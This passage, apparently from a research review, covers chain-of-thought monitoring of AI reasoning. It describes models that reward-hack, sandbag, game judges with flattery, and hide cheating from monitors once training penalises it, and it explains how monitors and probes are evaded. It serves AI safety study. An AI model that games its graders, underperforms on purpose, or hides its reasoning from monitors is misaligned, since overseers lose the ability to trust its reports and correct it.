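In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to test traces on more than one kind of cheating. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, and the trace doesn't have to record everything the model computed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the working.

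The suite gets its labels in three ways. In intervention tests, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheated.

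The basic score, used above to compare Models A and B, is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

Intervention tests need a correction, because some of the behaviour would have happened anyway. The correction uses the fraction $R$ from the thyroid experiment, which here is the share of the behaviour that the intervention accounts for. If the monitor flags a share $h$ of the cases where the behaviour occurred under the intervention, and correctly leaves alone shares $t_1$ and $t_0$ of the remaining cases with and without the intervention, its score is

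$$\min\left(1, \frac{h}{R}\right)\sqrt{t_1 t_0}$$

The monitor can therefore get a perfect score without flagging the hacks that would have happened anyway. Yan and Hewitt used this scoring method, treating the flawed reward as the intervention. On the coding task, the smaller gpt-oss model hacked in 67% of answers with the flawed reward and 15% with the correct one, so $R$ is about 0.78. Random guessing would score about 0.32, but the monitor averaged 0.27 on this model and 0.00 on Nemotron. It produced few false positives but missed so many hacks that it scored worse than guessing.

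OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models of the time were fairly monitorable on its own suite of evaluations. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Stronger monitors also did better, and extra thinking time improved a monitor faster when it could read the reasoning.

Monitoring became easier with longer reasoning but harder with larger models. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its traces were easier to monitor. Using the small model this way requires extra computation or slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability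 tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

A developer can also ask for more reasoning after the fact. OpenAI kept the original prompt, trace and answer in context and asked the model questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor read the reasoning that the model wrote before replying. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The replies helped less than the reasoning. On the calf question, a developer could ask the model whether it wrote any sentence mainly to raise the score. That might bring out a plan that the first trace omitted, but a model that has merely picked up a habit of reassuring people may have nothing to report.

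OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether sycophancy shows in a model's reasoning, but the average obscures this. The result is especially relevant because sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy, is the behaviour in the suite that most resembles pleasing a judge. A model can be sycophantic simply by choosing what to agree with.

### Results on newer models

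OpenAI now reports scores from this suite in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, and has added them to the cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the process, Guan and colleagues found that one apparent decline was not real. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, the monitor's score seemed to fall late in a training run. By then the model had nearly stopped sandbagging, and many of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers, so the monitor was marked down for not detecting sandbagging where there was none.

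The error came from keeping every problem on which the intervention seemed to raise the rate of bad behaviour. With 30 samples in each condition, about half of the problems with no real effect will show a small increase by chance. The revised method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. If fewer than a tenth of the problems qualify, it reports no score. In the sandbagging test, this rule removed the late results that had suggested a decline.

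The decline for GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw the actions as well as the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that scores on some tests stayed close to perfect or close to Sol's, and attributes the decline to tests of destructive actions, a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena, and health queries. The post suggests that these are places where a model's reasoning could be held against it, but also allows for the less sinister explanation that the model needs written reasoning less on some tasks than on others.

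OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a cheating test in which the researchers could verify every success. They instructed Astra to break into a decoy storage system and capture a secret planted in it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. It caught a substantially smaller share when the prompt mentioned such a monitor, even though the prompt didn't ask Astra to evade it. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

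Here the actions revealed the attack when the reasoning didn't, the reverse of what happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment. The two tests differ in more than the model, because breaking into a decoy is far more conspicuous than calling `exit(0)`, and OpenAI had ordered the attack. Even so, monitoring has come to depend more on evidence besides the reasoning trace.

Models may also be able to manipulate these scores. OpenAI asked each model to make itself easier or harder to monitor on a set of coding tasks from the suite. Sol's results barely changed. Astra gave the monitor less evidence of its hacks when asked to be harder to monitor, but it could not make itself easier to monitor on request.

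### From test exploits to judge exploits

Cheating on a unit test usually takes some planning and leaves an artefact, such as a skipped test or an altered file. The model has to find the tests, work out what they check and get past them by some other route. Its chain of thought can reveal the plan at any of these steps, and the artefact remains even if it doesn't. A flattering paragraph may involve no plan and leave no artefact. The model needs no plan to end the answer about the swollen calf with "You were right to take this seriously", and nothing in the record marks that sentence as an exploit. A text search would find every answer that contains it, but couldn't separate the answers where the patient needed encouragement from those that included it only because judges reward it.

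Astra's sandbagging results show how much harder monitoring is when there is no artefact to check, since a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. One layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which read the reasoning and the answers but not the instruction to underperform, caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. A monitor that read only the reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's, even when the prompt told Sol to avoid detection, but less than 11% of Astra's under the same instruction. Because OpenAI asked for the behaviour, these figures measure the models' ability to hide sandbagging, not their tendency to do so. They suggest that a monitor for judge gaming should look for that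 behaviour specifically, but that this will not help if the plan is missing from the reasoning.

Baker and colleagues also briefly report that their monitors were less effective against simple hacks that need little planning and use superficial patterns, special formatting or trigger phrases to fool a reward model (a model trained to score answers). They give no recall figures, and they consider such hacks generally less consequential than incorrect code. That judgment is reasonable for an unnecessary heading, but much less so for a confident tone that persuades someone with a blood clot to delay seeking care.

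The lack of artefacts also makes the monitor harder to improve. *hacktrace* (2026) trains a monitor for code on labels that come partly from hidden tests, which the monitor never sees. That monitor can learn from attempted shortcuts as well as successful ones. Medical advice has no hidden tests, so the labels would have to come from people or another model, both of which have the blind spots already described.

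A judge's biases are also harder to fix. OpenAI's staff could fix the bug that made `exit(0)` work once they knew about it, but a judge's preference for firm answers doesn't come from a single faulty line of code. A developer who lowers the reward for firmness may also penalise answers that are firm for good reason.

Some judge exploits resemble code exploits. Inventing the clinical study takes planning, and a reader can look the study up and find that it doesn't exist. Monitors' recall on such fabrications might be closer to what OpenAI measured on code. The sentence that reassures the patient is more comparable to Scruples and the word-limit task, where monitors did poorly.

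## What happens to the traces when training penalises them

A developer whose monitor finds gaming in the traces can lower the reward of every answer the monitor flags. But the monitor flags an answer only if the model games the judge and writes this in its trace, so the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer gaming the judge or by leaving the gaming out of the trace.

Suppose that the medical-advice model starts with 60% honest answers, 38% that game the judge and say so in the trace, and 2% that game it silently. The judge accepts 40% of the honest answers and all of the gamed ones. An accepted answer earns 1 unless the monitor flags it, and every other answer earns 0. As before, the monitor flags 95% of stated gaming and 1% of everything else. The average reward $\bar r$ is then 0.396 for an honest answer, 0.05 for stated gaming and 0.99 for silent gaming. In the simplified picture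 of training used earlier, each update multiplies the weight of each kind of answer by $e^{\eta \bar r}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the shares develop as follows:

| Updates | Honest | Stated gaming | Silent gaming | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 36.7% |
| 30 | 70% | 16% | 14% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 57% | 6% | 37% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.1% | 93% | 1.1% |

The penalty reduces gaming at first, from 40% of answers to 30% after 30 updates. But silent gaming grows throughout because it gets more reward than honest work. By update 100 it makes up 93% of answers, and the monitor flags about 1%, mostly by accident. Without the penalty, gaming would have reached a slightly higher 99.6% of answers, but 95% of it would still have been stated in the traces.

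This can happen without the model intending to deceive the monitor. It depends on how often silent gaming occurs at the start of training and how much more reward it gets than honest work. Silent gaming would have little advantage if the judge accepted almost every honest answer. And if a tactic needed long written planning, training might have no silent version to reinforce.

### OpenAI's experiment with a penalty

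Baker and colleagues tested this on the coding tasks where an agent could edit its own unit tests and a monitor reading only the reasoning had caught almost every cheat. They changed the reward so that a run had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The resulting agent wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In one example from the paper, the agent reasons about a few strategies and which files to check, then edits a unit test so that it passes trivially.

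The researchers also tried using the monitor only after training, by drawing up to 32 solutions from an agent until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly for the penalised agent but stayed low for the unpenalised one. However, midway through training, the unpenalised agent often failed to produce any solution that the monitor would accept.

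A developer could in principle stop training before the model starts hiding its cheating. Baker and colleagues could see when this happened because they had the original tests, but a developer who scores medical advice with a judge would see only rising scores and fewer flags, just as they would if the training had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended that developers avoid strong direct optimisation of the reasoning and keep it for monitoring, even if the models are somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. They also suggested showing users a summary written by a separate model, which removes one reason to make the reasoning presentable.

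Baker and colleagues say that hacks this simple were possible only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. That offers little reassurance about judge gaming, because it often leaves no visible artefact.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports a similar sequence in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On simple Python problems with a monitor in the reward, the model hacked less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned to hacking as its traces became uninformative. On two other tasks, the traces became misleading even when the reward ignored the monitor. One task used hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. In an example from the paper, the model reasons plausibly about the geometry of two melting snowballs and then answers −50. Adding the monitor to the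 reward made the traces more misleading.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on checkable tasks can instead make reasoning easier to monitor, with larger gains on problems of medium difficulty than on very hard ones. The planted flaw may explain much of the difference, since honest reasoning about a snowball does not help a model that is going to answer −50.

### How a judge that never sees the trace can change it

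The usual way to follow Baker and colleagues' advice is to hide the reasoning from the judge and score only the answer. This removes the direct penalty on the trace, but training on the answer can still change the trace. Baker and colleagues pointed out that the same weights produce both, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. The trace can also change because the answer depends on it. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, rewarding the answers reinforces the reasoning as well.

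The research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* calls this feedback spillover and demonstrates it in Qwen3-4B, another small open model. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and the researchers penalised the word "detector" in its final explanation. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared, although it was relevant to the task.

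In a second experiment, the model had to submit an answer to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the correct answer so that honest work could not find it. The model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the answer from the program or by changing the program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model kept reading the variable of that name and passed just as often. They then replaced this penalty with a model judge, which read only the short explanation accompanying each command and penalised mentions of reading the program. These mentions became less common in both the explanations and the reasoning. In most runs, the model wrote in its explanation that it could not read the program, but read it in the same turn.

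The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower with the judge than without it, so hiding the cheating initially seemed to reduce performance. One of the researchers later reported a run four times as long in which the model passed 87% of the time and mentioned the cheating even less. When asked how hard they had searched for the effect, they said the word penalties were the first things they tried, though they had needed to adjust the judge's prompt. Using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer sometimes preserved the penalised word, but results varied a lot between runs.

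The same mechanism could teach a model to stop mentioning its judge. Suppose that the advice about the swollen calf sometimes includes the remark "a grader would want the warning signs here". This is odd in a message to a patient, so the judge marks it down and training makes such remarks rarer in the answers. They may then become rarer in the trace too, while the firm tone still earns points. This could happen even though the judge has read no reasoning and the developer has followed the standard advice. The idea extrapolates from experiments on other kinds of talk, but it is one possible explanation for the falls in visible metagaming before release that a later section describes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Hadida and colleagues that obfuscation learned from supervising outputs can carry over to tasks that were not in training.

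Developers put other indirect pressures on traces, such as penalising length to save money. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a length penalty cut the median reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing its accuracy on science questions. But a judge's rating of how much of the necessary reasoning the traces contained fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale of 0 to 1. Baker and colleagues fixed the bugs that their monitor revealed, but worried that hacks that never appear in the reasoning would survive this process and that training could gradually reinforce them. The researchers had seen no evidence of this.

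### Training against monitors that make mistakes

How quickly a model learns to evade a penalty depends on the monitor's errors and the size of the penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied both in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, so their monitors used its answers or internal activations. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about traces, but it shows in detail how a model adapts to a monitor, and two of its three tasks are close to open-ended work.

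In the coding task, the model could overwrite the function that ran its tests. In the medical task, patients asked questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient, to imitate a judge that favours correct answers but also gives some credit for agreeing with the patient. In the biography task, the reward combined the number of facts, the proportion that were true and a judge's score for quality, so the model could increase its reward by inventing details. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

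The experiments used two kinds of monitor: a model judge that scored each answer for signs of hacking, and a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. On the coding task, most runs learned to hack despite a penalty from either monitor. Against the probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already misclassified, and later its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift. Against the judge, the model added more text that explained or justified its hacks. Each kind of added text correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so none accounts for much of the evasion alone.

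For comparison, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model can learn to exploit them during training, which it can't do with random errors.

The researchers' estimate for the 90% monitor shows what random errors do to the incentive. Passing the tests earned 3 points and compiling earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. A hack always passed but drew a flag 90% of the time, while an honest attempt passed about 35% of the time and drew a flag 10% of the time:

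$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8 \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest work scores higher, and it stays that way because the model cannot raise its chance of escaping a flag. With a real monitor, the 90% catch rate can fall during training. If the model finds a style of hack that the monitor catches only half the time, the hack is worth 2 points on average, which is more than honest work earns.

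A better judge was a partial remedy. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones kept more of it during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved one judge and made another worse. Switching judges after training is a weak safeguard. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, three other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, although the model had never trained against them.

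As the monitor's part in the reward grew, the model hacked less often, but its activations shifted more in ways that evaded the probe. In the harshest setting, with a double-weight penalty that grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Light penalties failed because the model could accept them and hack anyway. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, though the model could still find hacks that the probe missed. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit with judges.

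Hacking was also less common on easier problems, as expected from the arithmetic at the start of this section. Every unmonitored run learned to hack when the model could solve about 20% of the problems before training, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve about half, and those runs started hacking later.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, swapped hard problems for easier ones, used a stronger judge, and dropped answers flagged by the probe. On the medical task, the original probe had not helped and the original judge had helped only a little. The improved versions cut sycophantic agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with little or no loss of performance. On biographies, the improved judge reduced hallucination by 86 points, but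 the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking became more common.

These results are encouraging for open-ended tasks, but the researchers had planted the flaws and knew what to measure. They could compare the advice with a physician's answer to confirm that agreement with mistaken patients had fallen. A developer without such a reference could not make that check.

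### When developers grade reasoning by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both found that their graders sometimes read reasoning that was supposed to stay out of the reward. OpenAI found its cases in 2026 by building a system to detect the mistake and running it over past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no change in the monitorability score, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

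Redwood, a safety research organisation, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Its main objection was that both tests look for broad effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 runs in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The grader's average scores would barely move, and the monitorability score might not move at all, but over a very large amount of training the model could learn to leave such remarks out. Redwood thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such concerning statements.

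OpenAI had also tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any affected released model. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but noted that rare remarks might change faster or slower.

Penalising the traces seems more likely to remove remarks about a judge than remarks about power. Remarks about a judge are probably more common, and one such as "judges mark firm answers up" gives a grader an immediate reason to lower the score. OpenAI's monitorability suite would be a poor way to detect the loss, since scores on its sycophancy test were very low to begin with.

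Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure, in which a technical error let the reward function see the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 post from Redwood, argues that a few hours of checking should have found it. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. The same check would almost certainly have missed an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. To catch such rare errors, the post suggests rewriting the reasoning in some runs, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes.

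Readers of the post disagreed about how much harm the larger error could have done. The affected episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. One reader argued that the reasoning would not affect the score on such tasks, which depends only on whether the model completed them. Another replied that a reward model would penalise a stated intention to cheat. The reply is more convincing for office work, where grading a report or presentation probably requires a judge. Another comment said that Anthropic found no significant effect on its monitorability tests when it reduced the exposure from 7.8% of episodes in Opus 4.7 to a much lower level in Opus 4.8.

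Even without such accidents, the traces may be less candid than they seem. One of the post's authors guesses that Anthropic's models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that spillover from training on outputs contributed more to this than the accidents did.

### Training models to write more down

Training may be able to add information to traces as well as remove it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to do this before reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with seven types of cue that pointed to wrong answers. When a cue swayed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't acknowledge it, another model edited the reasoning to admit the cue's influence. Turpin and colleagues trained the model on these edited traces for two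 types of cue, then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded the wrong answers indicated by all seven.

Their main measure is the share of all answers that are hacks the trace does not admit. In the notation used earlier for gaming and stated gaming, this is $p(1-v)$. After reinforcement learning, every version of the model followed the cues almost all the time, so $p$ was close to 1 and only $v$ could make a difference. For the five cues absent from the edited traces, the results were:

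| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Hacks admitted in the trace | Answers that were unadmitted hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 94% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues gave the worst result. It reduced hacking at first, but the flawed reward then taught the model to hack again, and by then the model no longer tended to mention cues. Training the model to admit cues did not conflict with the reward, which rewarded hacks equally whether or not the trace admitted them. The admission rate rose from 43% before reinforcement learning to 94% during it, perhaps because writing about a cue makes the model more likely to follow it.

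Late in training, the model attributed its answers to cues almost every time, even when a cue had made no difference, so its admissions became less useful. Turpin and colleagues suspect that a more realistic mix of tasks would prevent this. They also warn that on complex tasks, training a model to discuss hacks might lead it to hacks it would not otherwise have found. The method would be harder to apply to judge gaming, because these cues were visible in the prompt and the researchers could remove them to see whether the answer changed. To collect similar examples for the calf question, a developer would need a judge with a known bias and a way to tell which answers the bias had shaped.

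*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a method that needs no labelled examples. It rewards traces that carry information about the answers they lead to. For each prompt $x$, the model produces a group of $K$ traces $z_k$ with their answers $o_k$, and the reward for pair $i$ compares how probable the answer is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

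$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose $K$ is 16 and an answer has probability 0.5 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 is 0.125, so the trace makes the answer four times as likely as average, and $\hat I_i$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the trace is so generic that the answer is equally likely after any of the 16, the reward is zero. The average of $\hat I_i$ over many samples estimates the mutual information between trace and answer, given the prompt.

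The researchers added this reward to training that also penalised traces flagged by a monitor. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the monitor stayed about as accurate as when they directly rewarded traces that led the monitor to the right verdict, a method that requires labels. The model unlearned hacking on the Python task and never began hacking on the mathematics task. The gains were weaker on a third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where the model could pass by submitting something trivial. This task is the closest of the three to open-ended work, because no simple program can confirm that a translation is faithful, so a model judge had to decide.

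In their follow-up, Anwar and colleagues used the same idea to repair a model that had already learned to hide its hacks. They concentrated the reward on the least informative traces and added a constraint that discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from a given trace, because it could in principle develop a private code otherwise. On the Python task, the monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Hacking fell from 86% of answers to 27%, so much of the improvement came from the model switching to honest solutions. Without the constraint, recall reached 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged a fifth of the answers that were not hacks.

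This objective rewards traces for predicting the answer, which is a problem for detecting judge gaming because a trace can predict the answer without giving the reason for it. "I'll end with a reassuring summary" predicts the ending of the calf advice very well and would earn a good reward, but it doesn't show why the model chose that ending. The underlying theory assumes that a monitor is looking for a property of the output, such as whether code passes hidden tests or whether an answer contains an invented clinical study. It doesn't cover the model's motive, which isn't a property of the output.

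One experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* bears more directly on motive. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with this objective on prompts that asked for harmful or deceptive acts, half of which contained clues that the situation was a test. The share of traces that mentioned being evaluated rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with the strongest constraint on changes in behaviour, and fell to 7.2% with the weakest. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the run with the strongest constraint, the model also complied with harmful requests much less often, 11.5% of the time instead of 34.2%. The extra mentions of evaluation may therefore reflect awareness that the model already had, or a change in how it approached the prompts, and the researchers leave this open.

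## Controlled experiments with judge-scored open-ended tasks

Nobody can search medical advice for judge gaming the way OpenAI searched code for skipped tests. Researchers can instead build a flaw into the judge and watch for when a model starts to exploit it. Wang and colleagues did this in CHERRL, the environment with the biased judges mentioned earlier.

CHERRL scores every answer twice. One judge applies the rubric as usual. A second judge checks only whether the answer has one chosen feature, and returns $b = 1$ if it does and $b = 0$ if it doesn't. The model trains on the combined score:

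$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The rubric judge surely has its own biases, but the gap between the two scores consists only of the planted bonus. To check the clean score, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand. On a scale of 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tried four biases on HealthBench, a dataset of medical conversations, and VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with specific constraints.

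| Dataset | Bias | What the judge rewards | Gaming starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | Closings with phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | A rigid three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | A closing claim that the answer meets the user's need | 460 | 0.57 |
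| VerInstruct | Self-praise | A postscript praising the answer or its compliance | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Polite or reassuring closings | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Format | A rigid structure | Never | – |

Gaming counts as having started once the gap between the scores is large enough and the feature is common enough among top-scoring answers. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.1 means a fifth of all answers earn it. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds for the gap and the frequency, and used the starting step that came up most often. For the HealthBench lexical bias, every pair gave a step between 91 and 95. For the VerInstruct format bias, the steps ranged from 301 to 443, so step 301 is a rough estimate of when a gradual change began.

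The gaming hurt performance on HealthBench and IFBench. Training with the clean judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the VerInstruct experiment, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a separate instruction-following test, while the model trained with the clean judge scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by another model, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. A developer who checked the training only with Arena-Hard would have preferred the self-praising model.

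### Why models find some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 training steps, before gaming had started in any run. It is the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a weaker answer has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Within each dataset, gaming started sooner when this ratio was higher. But only two of the six ratios exceed 1, so the pattern is mostly that models are slow to exploit features that tend to come with weaker answers.

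The simplified picture of training used earlier predicts this. Suppose answers with the feature have a clean score $\delta$ higher on average than answers without it. The odds of producing the feature then grow by a factor of $e^{\eta(b+\delta)}$ per update, where $b$ is now the size of the bonus. The phrase in the earlier example, which was unrelated to quality, took about 118 updates to spread. If answers with the phrase had clean scores 0.3 lower on average, it would take about 294. Selection can therefore produce this pattern without any plan.

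*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides stronger support for selection, though on mathematics problems with known answers. It studies 14 crude exploits, such as answering with nothing but "{" or "Thought process:", which some model judges mark as correct even when they are given the right answer. It predicts which exploit a small model will learn first by multiplying how often the model already produces each one by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, an exploit that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step.

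In the 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so was always the one with the highest product of the judge's acceptance rate and the model's initial rate of using it. The acceptance rate alone predicted the right exploit in 6 of these runs, and the initial rate alone in 2. In two runs, blocking the leading exploit delayed gaming by only 10 to 20 steps before another took over. When a model answers only "{", it has written no plan for a monitor to find. The exploits were so rare in the original model, at 19 of 174,760 answers, that the researchers first had to plant them through fine-tuning, so the experiment shows which available exploit takes hold first but gives little evidence about how a model comes up with one.

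Rarity may also explain the two CHERRL settings where gaming never appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite closings are too uncommon in instruction-following, and rigid formats too uncommon in medical answers, for the model to find the bonus before the runs ended. They did not test this with longer runs.

The CHERRL models may still have planned to game their judge. A model with such a plan would have to produce a feature before it could learn that the feature raised its score, so planned gaming might well produce the same order. The evidence for the order is also weak. With three starting steps per dataset, the predicted order would occur by chance in both datasets about one time in 36.

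The simplified formula also overstates the effect of the bonus. On the HealthBench lexical bias, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of gaming from step 133 to step 70, a drop of nearly half. The formula predicts a drop of roughly two-thirds if the feature is unrelated to quality. One likely reason is that the training method, GRPO, compares the answers to each prompt with one another and rescales their rewards, so a bigger bonus does not produce a proportionally bigger update.

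### Reading the log and reading the reasoning

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a training log for the point where gaming starts. For each answer, the agent sees the training step, the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the overall score. It doesn't see the clean score, the planted bias or the model's reasoning. It can sample answers from any step, run its own analyses in Python and record its hypotheses. In successful searches, it compares early answers with late ones, settles on a suspicious pattern and then narrows down when that pattern began to spread.

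The best version was off by 20 steps on average over the six runs with gaming. Its estimate fell within the range given by the 12 threshold pairs in four runs and missed it by 5 or 6 steps in the other two. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were less accurate. One of them, based on Claude Opus, put the start of the format gaming 180 steps too early.

The agent was better at identifying when the gaming occurred than at describing it. For example, it attributed the reassuring closings on HealthBench to "meta_commentary_padding". The evaluation also has no false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained gaming. The two settings where gaming never appeared would have been useful controls.

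Wang and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the reasoning, the closest thing to a direct test of whether judge gaming shows up there. The monitor, Qwen3.5-plus, received the prompt, the trace and the answer for three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. It raised an alarm in all three VerInstruct runs with gaming but in none of the HealthBench runs. The results were the same when the monitor also received the score.

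The HealthBench misses are striking because the monitor could also see the answers, where the rewarded closings should have been common by late in training. Perhaps the traces contained no plan, or perhaps the monitor had no basis for flagging a single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask", since the pattern is suspicious only when compared with earlier answers. The sample was also small. If 1% of traces state a plan, 48 traces have only a 38% chance of including at least one.

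The alarms on VerInstruct are no easier to interpret. The monitor dated the self-praise gaming 146 steps too early, and its estimates typically varied by about 160 steps across repeated tests, compared with 8 for the log-reading agent. It interpreted the format bias as "evaluator-preference targeting", which suggests a plan aimed at a judge, but it may have based that interpretation on the answers. Wang and colleagues do not count how many traces contain a stated intention to please the judge, so the experiment gives no estimate of $v$, the share of gamed answers whose traces contain one.

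### When the rubric itself is the flaw

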